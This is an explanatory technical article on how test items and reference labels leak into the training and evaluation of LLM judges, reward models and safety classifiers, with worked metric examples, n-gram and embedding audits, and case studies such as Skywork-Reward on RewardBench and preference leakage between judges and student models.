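# Detecting contamination and leakage in evaluation sets for LLM judges and safety classifiers

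## Evaluators, their test sets and the development-holdout split

Developers use AI systems called evaluators to check other AI systems. LLM judges are large language models that grade or compare the outputs of other models. Reward models give a response a numerical score. Safety classifiers, also called guardrail models, label text as harmful or acceptable. Builders test each of these evaluators by running it on items that already have correct labels and counting how often it gets them right. The count is misleading if the items or their labels have already influenced the evaluator through its training data, its prompt or the choices of the people tuning it. One warning sign is that the evaluator scores better on the items its builders worked with than on items they set aside.

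### What goes in and what comes out

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing grading instructions, a user's question and one or more responses. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judging (scoring one response), pairwise judging (choosing the better of two) and listwise judging (judging several at once). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a reference-guided format, in which the prompt also contains a model answer. In a widely copied pairwise prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, reprinted in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the judge writes a short explanation and then ends with A, B, or C for a tie. For example, if the question asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, and answer A is 100 °C and answer B is 90 °C, the judge should write a sentence or two of reasoning and then the letter A.

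A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Its builders usually train it on pairs of responses, one that people preferred (the "chosen" response) and one they did not (the "rejected" response). Under the standard Bradley-Terry model of preference, the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r)), where r_c and r_r are their scores, so only the difference between the scores matters. If the 100 °C answer gets 2.1 and the 90 °C answer gets −0.4, the difference is 2.5 and the implied probability is about 92%.

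A safety classifier takes a prompt, a response or both and outputs a label. For example, it might output "unsafe" for "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away?" Meta's Llama Guard produces "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and *TWGuard* (2026) converts that token's probability into a graded score, so "unsafe" at probability 0.9 scores 0.9 and "safe" at probability 0.7 scores 0.3.

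When a classifier has more than two labels, the tester has to decide how to count the extra ones. Alibaba's Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial". *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) counted it as unsafe, and Qwen Guard caught 84% of the unsafe items. Counting it as safe would have lowered the figure to 47%.

### Items, verdicts and reference labels

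An evaluator's test set is a list of items, each with a reference label. The evaluator's output on an item is its verdict, and the score comes from comparing verdicts with reference labels.

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, offers a plain case. An LLM judge there decides whether an agent's answer is correct. To check the judge, human annotators labelled 300 instances "yes" or "no", at least two people to each, with the question, the agent's answer and a reference answer in front of them. The judge matched the humans on 92.67% of the instances. (The reference answer is part of the item. The reference label is the humans' yes or no.)

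A test item for a reward model is usually a prompt with ranked responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs most of its 1,865 prompts with one chosen and three rejected responses. The verdict is right if the chosen response scores highest of the four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% on the older two-response tests.

A reference label is not necessarily true. Harsh and colleagues assembled 79,331 items for safety classifiers from four public datasets, and most of the reference labels were produced by a machine. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the items, and its labels come from the Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, with a threshold of 0.5. Human annotators labelled BeaverTails, and the other two datasets consist of adversarial prompts that count as unsafe by design.

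### Accuracy, error rates, F1, AUC and kappa

The usual metrics are all calculated from a confusion table, which shows how often each verdict occurs with each reference label. The table below gives Harsh and colleagues' results for Qwen Guard as percentages of all items, which sum to 100.1 because of rounding. The positive class is "unsafe".

| | Verdict: unsafe | Verdict: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label: unsafe | 46.0 (true positives, TP) | 8.8 (false negatives, FN) |
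| Reference label: safe | 20.9 (false positives, FP) | 24.4 (true negatives, TN) |

| Metric | Formula | Value for this table |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.70 |
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.84 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.46 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.69 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) | 0.39 |

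In the formula for kappa, P_o is the observed agreement, which here is the accuracy. P_e is the agreement expected by chance if verdicts and labels kept their overall proportions but were unrelated. Qwen Guard flags about 67% of items and about 55% are unsafe, so P_e is 0.67 × 0.55 + 0.33 × 0.45, or roughly 0.52. An accuracy of 0.70 is therefore only about 0.18 above chance. For comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of human annotators on its own grading task, and counts a judge as human-like if its kappa falls within one standard deviation of that average.

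*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) points out that kappa can be low while raw agreement is high if one label dominates. If two judges each prefer model A on 95 of 100 items and agree on 92, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is 0.16.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires graded scores rather than just safe or unsafe labels. The tester moves the threshold for calling an item unsafe across the full range of scores and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each setting. A single confusion table gives only one point on this curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

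### What a wrong score does downstream

Suppose a share π of a model's outputs is harmful. An evaluator will flag a share of π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Suppose also that its builders measured a true positive rate of 0.95 on a leaked test set, but the real rate is 0.75 and there are no false positives. If 20% of the model's outputs are harmful, the evaluator flags 15%. The builders correct for the misses they know about by dividing by 0.95, which gives just under 16%, and they have no reason to suspect an error.

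Evaluator errors also distort comparisons between models. If the evaluator has the same error rates on two models, the reported difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). At Qwen Guard's rates in the table above, a true difference of ten points would be reported as about four.

In deployment, errors do more direct harm. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for guardrail models, notes that false positives block harmless content and annoy users, while false negatives expose users to unsafe content. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard missed 75% of the unsafe items in the test by Harsh and colleagues. A team that believed a much better figure would be running a filter that misses most unsafe content.

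Errors in reward models spread furthest. In Lambert's description of reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's responses, and an optimizer adjusts the language model's weights to raise those scores. This training also passes the reward model's errors on to the language model.

So the test of the evaluator needs to be sound. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that third-party testers validate LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample. But this only helps if the sample has not already influenced the judge's development.

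### The development set and the holdout

The development set contains the labelled items that builders could see and use while choosing prompts, thresholds, training data or models. The holdout contains labelled items that should not have influenced those choices. The gap is the development score minus the holdout score on the same metric, so it is positive when the evaluator does better on the development set.

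The International Network's guidance recommends a three-way split with no overlap between the sets: two to five items for initial exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final measurement. The percentages are a rule of thumb. The first two sets together make up the development set, and the third is the holdout. The guidance calls tuning on the data used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in measuring what language models can do, and the same applies to testing a judge.

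Whether a set is a holdout depends on how people have used it, not on its name. Lambert suggests, as an exercise, building a "held-out" evaluation of 50 to 200 examples for reward models, small enough to use while tuning hyperparameters. This is sensible advice, but a set used that way is a development set. A Google blog post on machine-learning competitions explains more generally that once a team changes its model in response to a holdout score, the model depends on the holdout and the holdout's classic guarantee no longer applies.

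One remedy is to give developers no access to the test data. The US standards agency NIST does this in an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with vision-language models, but an evaluator's holdout could work the same way.

Why should the two scores agree in the first place? Take an evaluator that neither set has influenced, and let p be the share of the whole population of items on which its verdict is right. Draw items independently from that population and send each one to the development set or the holdout by a coin toss. The coin knows nothing about the item. The chance of a right verdict is therefore p for every item in either set, the expected accuracy is p on both, and the expected gap is zero. It makes no difference whether the evaluator is good or bad. (F1 and kappa are ratios, so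 their expected values can differ very slightly if the two sets are of different sizes.)

The argument holds only if the items are independent, and preference data often aren't. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs for each prompt. Lambert notes that such pairs are highly correlated. If the pairs are split at random, many holdout pairs will share a prompt with pairs in the development set, and tuning on those development pairs will influence the holdout score. Splitting by prompt rather than by pair avoids this.

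### Leakage, and other things that open a gap

Leakage is any path by which information about test items or their labels reaches the evaluator or the people tuning it. It can be informal, as when an engineer rewrites a judge's prompt after reading its mistakes on the holdout.

Input contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in the evaluator's training data or prompt. Lambert says this happens most often through web scraping. Label contamination means that the evaluator under test, or a related model, produced or influenced the reference labels. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, for instance, two language models graded the responses, and a response got a label only when both agreed. A judge built on either model would be scored partly against its own earlier output.

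We would expect a positive gap if the development items had leaked and the holdout had not, but quite a few other things also produce one.

A gap between development and holdout scores can arise by chance. For an evaluator with a true accuracy of 80% and two sets of 200 items each, the standard error of the gap is four points, so a four-point gap means little. Selection optimism is the upward bias in a development score that comes from trying many variants and keeping the one that did best on that set. Class mix also matters because some metrics depend on it. If its error rates stayed the same, Qwen Guard's F1 would fall from 0.76 to about 0.28 on a set in which only 10% of items were unsafe.

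The label definition may differ between the sets. When Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity cut in their reference labels from 0.5 to 0.6, Qwen Guard's F1 dropped from 0.76 to 0.58 with no change to the classifier. The holdout may also be harder. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that image classifiers lost 11–14% in accuracy on a rebuilt test set, and attributes the loss to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning on the old one. Or the classifier may rely on dataset shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in particular datasets but have nothing to do with what the label means. Every safe item in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark comes from RealToxicityPrompts, so a classifier trained on such a mixture could score well by recognising the source, and then do badly on a holdout from somewhere else.

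### Why a zero gap does not clear an evaluator

Leakage can also be present with no gap at all. Let p be the evaluator's accuracy on fresh items, d the number of points it gains on a leaked item, and L_dev and L_hold the shares of leaked items in the two sets. The expected scores are p + d × L_dev and p + d × L_hold. Subtract one from the other and p drops out:

gap = d × (L_dev − L_hold)

The gap between development and holdout scores reflects the difference in leakage between the two sets, but not the leakage they share. If an evaluator gets 75% of fresh items and 95% of leaked items right, and 40% of each set has leaked, it scores 83% on both. The gap is then zero, even though both scores are eight points above the evaluator's accuracy on fresh items.

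If someone randomly splits a benchmark that has been on the web for two years, the randomisation that makes the two sets comparable also spreads the leaked items evenly between them. The better the randomisation, the less the leak affects the gap between the development and holdout scores. Label contamination is hidden in the same way if one model labelled every item before the split. If more of the holdout has leaked than of the development set, the gap turns negative, which is easily mistaken for a good result.

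The comparison can reveal a leak of this sort only if the holdout contains items that the evaluator could not have been exposed to. Malik and colleagues partly met this requirement by taking about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Once the benchmark is public, however, builders of later reward models can train on it, deliberately or not.

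## How test items reach an evaluator before the test

### Test data copied into training data

The most direct route is for a builder to load a benchmark's test file as training data. When the evaluator is a classifier, this leaks both the test texts and their labels, because a classifier trains on the two together. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training corpus included the test items of PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark, and adversarially altered versions of them. The classifier then reached an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard, with a false positive rate of 1%, and did no worse on the altered items than on the originals. *Baszta* attributes these scores to memorisation and leaves them out of its results. PL-Guard's careful annotation had made it attractive as training data as well as a test, and nobody noticed the overlap until an audit checked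 the corpus source by source.

Copying can also be partial. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, audited the training corpus of their own small guardrail model for Russian and English. They found that 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis-2.0, an English safety dataset from NVIDIA, overlapped with the corpus, even though the builders' filter was meant to keep that test set out. Leaving trivial matches aside, 176 of the 1,964 prompts were in the corpus word for word. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions), because the repository behind that set was also a training source.

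Oblakov and colleagues also flag a competitor, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard, whose training data comes partly from Aegis-2.0 and overlaps that dataset's holdout splits. It has the highest F1 on Aegis-2.0 prompts (0.87) of the fifteen guardrail models they compare, but four others score 0.86, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the overlap.

Test items may also reach an evaluator through the pretraining data of the language model it is built on. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on prompt-injection detectors, says the public prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of every detector built on a modern foundation model. This is plausible, but the report does not measure it. Whether the labels leak too depends on what the scraper collected. A copy of the dataset would normally have a label column next to the text, while a web page that quotes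 a jailbreak has only the prompt.

### Two datasets with one older source

A benchmark and a training set can share prompts because both draw on the same older dataset. RewardBench, the 2024 reward-model benchmark that preceded RewardBench 2, took its items from other evaluations such as LLMBar, some of which contain prompts derived from Alpaca, a widely used training dataset for language models. A team that trained a reward model on data derived from Alpaca could therefore have trained on RewardBench prompts without using RewardBench itself.

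The problem also spreads to later tests. Malik and colleagues point out that three of them reuse RewardBench's prompts with changes: RM-Bench changes the style, ReWordBench the surface wording, and M-RewardBench the language. A reward model that has trained on the RewardBench prompts may have an advantage on all four tests.

When a reward model's training and test sets take prompts from the same source, the prompts usually leak without the reference labels, because each team collects its own responses and preferences. Safety classifiers are more exposed because the reference label often applies to the prompt itself. If both datasets copy "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away?" from one source, they will probably copy the "unsafe" label too.

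### Synthetic data that reproduces known prompts

Many builders now have language models write their training prompts. In the Magpie method, for example, the builder gives a chat model only the opening of a conversation, up to where the user's question would begin. The model then writes the question and an answer to it. If the model memorised some prompts during its own training, some of the questions it writes will repeat them.

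This overlap is harder to trace than a copied file. An audit that checked the corpus source by source, as the PL-Guard audit did, would find only the name of the model that wrote the prompts. As with a shared source, the text usually leaks without the reference label. In the Magpie data discussed below, for example, a separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored several new responses to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected responses.

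### Test items in a judge's prompt

An LLM judge can receive test items through its prompt, without any training. Builders often include a few graded examples there to show what they want, and the handiest examples are in the test set, especially those the judge got wrong. Suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 test items right, and the builder copies five of its 20 mistakes into the prompt with the correct labels. If the judge repeats those five labels and its other answers stay the same, it will score 85 on the same test but be no better on new items.

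When a test item appears as an example in the judge's prompt, both its text and its label leak. The leak is larger if software picks the examples by looking up the labelled items most similar to the one being graded, because if the test set is in the pool, the nearest match to a test item is the item itself. Searching the training data will not reveal this leak, so the tester has to compare the test set with the prompt and with the pool the examples come from.

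### Skywork-Reward and RewardBench

The best-documented case of overlap in a reward model's training data involves both a shared source and synthetic data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, on about 82,000 preference pairs from public datasets. The larger model took first place on the RewardBench leaderboard. While writing the paper, they learned from the RewardBench team that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the RewardBench test. The suspect prompts were in Magpie Ultra, a subset that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B generated using the Magpie method.

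Nobody has established how these prompts got there, and Liu and colleagues describe the root cause as unclear. The RewardBench team suspected that Meta had trained Llama on them, so the model reproduced them when asked for new ones. The Alpaca connection makes this plausible, since the same old prompts could have gone into Llama's training data as well as LLMBar and RewardBench.

They then ran a script from the RewardBench maintainers on their dataset and two other preference datasets. The script looks for matching n-grams, which here are runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words. Version 0.2 of their dataset is the cleaned version of the original, version 0.1.

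| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match longer than 7 words | Contaminated training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

The first column of numbers counts each matched test prompt once, however many training prompts match it. The second counts the matching training prompts. In v0.1, the training data had about eight matching prompts for every matched test prompt.

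Liu and colleagues removed matching pairs only from Magpie Ultra. This cut the number of contaminated training prompts by 92%, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%, because 460 of them still had a match in another subset. The number of matched RewardBench prompts (first column) matters more for judging a test score, because the score is an average over test prompts and a single copy is enough to expose one of them. Liu and colleagues thought the remaining matches were probably benign.

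Preference 700K overlapped with more of RewardBench than the Skywork data did. Developers had used Preference 700K and Nectar to train many of the open reward models on the leaderboard, including several near the top, so the Skywork models were competing with others whose training data also overlapped with the benchmark.

If the overlap had inflated the scores, retraining on the cleaned data should have lowered them. It did not:

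| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, cleaned | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B, original | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, cleaned | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Liu and colleagues write that every category except Chat improved, but in their figures the larger model gained on Chat and lost 1.5 points on Chat Hard. Removing all the remaining matched prompts made almost no further difference. They suggest that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences different from those RewardBench measures, and they leave the question to future work.

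This fits with what had leaked, since the training pairs contained RewardBench's questions but with new responses from Llama and labels from ArmoRM. Seeing a question with other answers teaches a reward model rather little about which of the test's answers is right.

Still, a rise of half a point is weak evidence. The paper reports only one retrained model of each size, and deleting 5,000 pairs changes the training mixture as well as the overlap. On RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, Malik and colleagues measured 75.8 for the original 27B model and 75.3 for the cleaned one. The original scored 18 points lower than it had on RewardBench, and the cleaned model scored 19 points lower. If the overlap had inflated the original's RewardBench score, the original should have dropped more than the cleaned model.

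### Why RewardBench 2 used unseen human prompts

The RewardBench 2 team wanted new prompts to avoid overlap with downstream tests as well as with training data. People use a reward-model benchmark to predict how well a reward model will work downstream, for instance at picking good answers to a standard mathematics test. If the benchmark borrows prompts from that same test, a high correlation between the two may come partly from the shared prompts. Malik and colleagues name the correctness half of PPE as one benchmark with this risk, because its items come from five well-known evaluations. Among the earlier benchmarks they compare, only the other half of PPE, which uses human preferences, had unseen prompts. RMB also used real conversations, but took them from the already published part of a collection called WildChat.

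Most of RewardBench 2 is built from unreleased conversations from the same WildChat project. The team also made sure that the benchmark didn't overlap with twenty widely used evaluations, but this check didn't cover the datasets used to train reward models. The benchmark is protected from overlap with those datasets only where its prompts were previously unreleased, which excludes the 450 safety prompts taken from an existing dataset called CoCoNot.

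### How an n-gram search works

Most audits look for runs of words that the test and the training data share. Here is a search on an invented pair.

- Test prompt: "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away?"
- Training prompt: "My cat is stuck. How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is at work?"

1. Convert both prompts to lower case and strip the punctuation. The test prompt has 12 words and the training prompt has 17.
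2. Choose n, say 8, and list every run of eight consecutive words. The test prompt has 12 − 8 + 1 = 5 of them and the training prompt has 10.
3. Look up each run from the training prompt in the list from the test prompt. The prompts share an unbroken stretch of 11 words, from "how" to "is", which contains four runs of eight.
4. Divide by the number of runs in the test prompt. The overlap is 4/5, or 80%.
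5. Flag the pair if the overlap exceeds a threshold.

The threshold varies a good deal. *Tmax* (2026), which describes training data for agents that work in a computer terminal, flags a training task if it shares even one run of 13 tokens with a benchmark task. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.)

When the corpus is large, the auditor lists the n-grams in the small test set and then reads the corpus once. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) did this for a mathematics benchmark. Its audit stored about 311,000 distinct 13-grams from the benchmark as short numerical codes, each linked to the problems that contain it. The program then checked each 13-gram in the corpus against these codes, added one to a problem's count for each match, and saved some of the matching text for people to inspect.

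The choice of n largely determines the result. With n = 13, the search could never flag the neighbour prompt, which is only 12 words long. With a very small n, nearly everything matches. Oblakov and colleagues had to abandon their first rule, based on runs of four characters, because it deleted 92–96% of the candidate training rows. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tried seven values of n on the training data of a guardrail for AI agents. Short runs overlapped with the benchmarks because they consist mostly of common words, but at n = 10 and n = 13 there was no overlap. This is good evidence that nobody copied long passages of the benchmarks into the training data, though it doesn't rule out rewording.

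An auditor can check the search by planting copies of test items in the material being searched. When Oblakov and colleagues did this, exact copies scored an overlap of 1.0, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off scored at least 0.7.

### False alarms

Some long matches are just stock phrases. *SRPO* (2026) searched a training set for 8-grams from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and flagged three problems. The matching text in all three was common mathematical wording, like "find the value of x such that". Dropping the three problems lowered the score from 81.2 to 81.0.

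Templates cause the same trouble on a larger scale, since two unrelated writing tasks may open with the same paragraph of instructions. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a training prompt only if it matched a test prompt exactly, or if the two shared both wording and a specific detail, such as a quoted title, a named person or a long source text. This rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. It would presumably miss an inexact copy that contains no such detail.

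For safety classifiers, though, a shared template may be a real leak. In the audit by Oblakov and colleagues, 10% of the attack prompts in the S-Eval benchmark overlapped with the training data, all of them in one jailbreak category, where recall was 0.996. The matching text was the public wrapper that attackers put around a harmful request. Such wrappers are a large part of what a safety classifier has to recognise, and one trained on a wrapper labelled "unsafe" can flag the prompt while making little use of the request inside.

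A text match also doesn't establish whether the label leaked. In the invented pair, four-fifths of the test prompt's 8-grams appear in the training prompt, but a labeller might well mark the question about the cat "safe". Training the classifier on that label would make it more likely to get the test prompt wrong.

### Paraphrase and translation

N-gram matching can also easily miss a paraphrased test item. "What's the best way to enter the apartment next door when its tenant has gone out?" means much the same as the test prompt but shares no words with it, so no choice of n will find it. Exact matching misses even more. The audit in *Baszta* ignored differences in spacing and capitalization but otherwise required identical text, so one changed word would hide a copy.

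Translation has the same effect. The Russian and English prompt-injection sets from Oblakov and colleagues are translations of the same 4,417 items. The search found 27.1% overlap with the training corpus for the Russian set and 0.07% for the English one. Oblakov and colleagues warn that the low English figure does not show that the English items are independent of the training data, because many of the same attacks were in the corpus in Russian.

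### Embedding search

Embedding search compares texts by meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. This search should find the reworded question about the apartment next door, and with a multilingual model it can also find translations.

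*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes an audit that looked first for exact matches, then for shared 8-grams, and then for possible paraphrases, which it defined as pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. It skipped pairs above 0.95 on the grounds that exact matching would already have caught them. This leaves a small gap, because changing one word in the middle of a 12-word prompt produces a copy that is no longer exact and shares no 8-gram with the original, but may well have a cosine similarity above 0.95.

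The main weakness of embedding search is that two prompts can be close in meaning and still need different labels. "How do I get into my own flat when I have lost my keys?" would be close to the test prompt but is harmless. Builders of safety classifiers deliberately include such prompts so that the classifier learns more than the topic. Oblakov and colleagues pair harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject wherever they can. They found that a stricter rule for near matches, based on words rather than embeddings, deleted too many of the harmless prompts. An embedding threshold low enough to catch every paraphrase would also delete too many of them.

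A recent approach uses embeddings only to pick candidates and has a language model judge them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such a system for language-model training data. It first strips boilerplate from the prompts, then measures 8-gram and 13-gram overlap and the cosine similarity between short overlapping chunks. For each benchmark question, it selects the highest-scoring training samples. Those with a cosine of at least 0.75 or a word overlap of at least 0.5 go to Claude Opus 4.6, which labels the kind of contamination and rates its severity. The system removes samples rated 3 or higher if their label counts as contaminating. This should reduce false alarms from templates, but the audit then depends on the accuracy of another LLM judge.

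Auditors can't use any of these methods to search a corpus they don't have. Oblakov and colleagues searched the data they used to fine-tune their classifier, but not the pretraining data of Qwen3-0.6B, the model they started from.

### Rescoring without the overlapping items

An auditor who finds overlapping test items can remove them and score the evaluator again, which takes less work than retraining it without the overlap, as Liu and colleagues did. When Oblakov and colleagues removed the 199 exact matches from Aegis-2.0, their classifier's F1 went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Removing every item with at least 50% overlap lowered it to 0.809. On the S-Eval attack prompts, recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784 when they removed the jailbreak category with the shared wrappers.

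These changes are small for overlaps of 10–20%, but they are hard to interpret because the removed items may be easier or harder than the rest. If the exact matches in Aegis-2.0 were harder than average, memorisation could have raised the classifier's score on them to the average, and removing them would not change the overall score. The S-Eval drop could have occurred because the jailbreak category was easy, rather than because of memorisation.

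Oblakov and colleagues could not have learned anything from rescoring the Russian prompt-injection set. The classifier missed only four of the 4,417 attacks, so its recall of 0.999 would barely change whichever items they removed. They therefore decline to treat that figure as an independent estimate of how the classifier handles new attacks.

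## How reference labels become contaminated

Contaminated labels can inflate an evaluator's score because some of them repeat the evaluator's own mistakes. This can happen even if the evaluator has never seen a test item, so searching its training data for leaked test items won't detect it.

### When a model writes the labels

The simplest form of contamination occurs when a language model writes the reference labels and someone later tests that model, or a related one, against them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) notes that earlier reward-model benchmarks often took their labels from LLM judges, with some manual checking, and warns that these labels may reflect the judges' preferences. Its own benchmark uses crowd votes and answers that a program can check.

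*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) lists how the builders of seven benchmarks obtained their labels. The safety part of RewardBench 2 has the same weakness as its factuality part, because GPT-4o graded the responses against written rubrics and people checked only about half of its decisions.

Labels from a model can raise a related judge's score, but it is hard to say by how much. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports results for several judges on two versions of MT-Bench, one with human labels and one with labels from GPT-4. GPT-4o agreed with 80.8% of the human labels and 86.4% of the GPT-4 labels. AutoJ-13B, a much weaker judge, gained about as much (from 73.6% to 79.3%), and GPT-3.5 gained 4.2 points, so GPT-4o's gain may not be due to its relation to GPT-4. The two versions also differ in size, so the items with GPT-4 labels may be easier.

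### GPT-4 and RewardBench

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) that the original RewardBench no longer separates the best reward models fairly, partly because GPT-4 determined the reference labels for some prompts in the Chat Hard category. They say this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

The numbers behind this come from an earlier NVIDIA paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which compared NVIDIA's own 70B reward model with the original 27B Skywork model. The Skywork model scored 5.7 points higher on Chat Hard, so the paper compared the two models on each subset separately. The table adds the subset sizes from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024).

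| Chat Hard subset | Source of labels, according to the NVIDIA team | Pairs | NVIDIA 70B | Skywork 27B | Skywork's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Manual | Humans | 46 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 2.2 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | Humans | 134 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 0.8 |
| LLMBar Natural | Humans | 100 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 1.0 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 92 | 87.0 | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 47 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 19.2 |
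| MT-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 37 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 10.8 |

The Skywork model got 417 of the 456 pairs right, and the NVIDIA model got 391. Of the 26-pair difference, 23 pairs come from the three GPT-4 subsets. The NVIDIA team attributes this to Skywork's training on the OffsetBias dataset, which contains GPT-4 judgements. *OffsetBias* reports that its data raised a reward model's Chat Hard score, but useful training data would do that too.

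It isn't clear that GPT-4's *labels* caused this pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which introduced LLMBar, says the worse response in each adversarial pair was made to depart from the instruction. The label therefore follows from how the pair was built, and Lambert and colleagues say that people verified the pairs in RewardBench. Their descriptions of the GPTInst and GPTOut subsets suggest that GPT-4 supplied similar prompts for the first and unhelpful responses for the second. If so, the Skywork model may have benefited from familiarity with GPT-4's writing rather than with its labels.

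MT-Bench Hard is the clearer case because GPT-4 rated its responses, and each pair contains one response rated 7–8 and one rated 5–6. Some of these ratings are bad. Land and Bikel found a question about Japanese business etiquette for which the chosen answer includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. But this subset has only 37 pairs, and the two models' scores on it differ by four pairs.

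Some evidence also suggests that RewardBench's labels are mostly right. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students in language processing relabelled 50 items that the ten best reward models most often got wrong. Their majority votes agreed with 98% of the labels. This matters because copying GPT-4's verdict does no harm when GPT-4 is right. However, the 50 items came from the whole benchmark, and within its Chat Hard subset, Land and Bikel's method flags about 10% of the items it could analyse as likely mislabels.

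### The Preference Leakage study

For GPT-4's labels to favour other models, those models have to share its preferences. The most thorough experiments on this are in *Preference Leakage*, by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025). They tested whether an LLM judge favours "student" models, meaning models trained on text from the judge itself or from one of its relatives. They define three kinds of relatedness between the model that generates the training data and the judge:

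- **Same model.** One model does both jobs.
- **Inheritance.** One of the two is a fine-tuned version of the other, or has trained on its outputs.
- **Same family.** They are different versions or sizes of one product line, such as GPT.

The main experiment covers the same-model case. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, which gave three students of each size. They started from the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from other companies' models. The three models that generated the answers then judged each pair of students on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

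Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The preference leakage score for a pair of models is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

where AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2. The score is the average percentage by which a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its mean win rate from the two judges.

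On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, and Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the mean of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own Mistral student 63.2%, and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the mean of 54.05%. The score is the average of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

| Student | Generators and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
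|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
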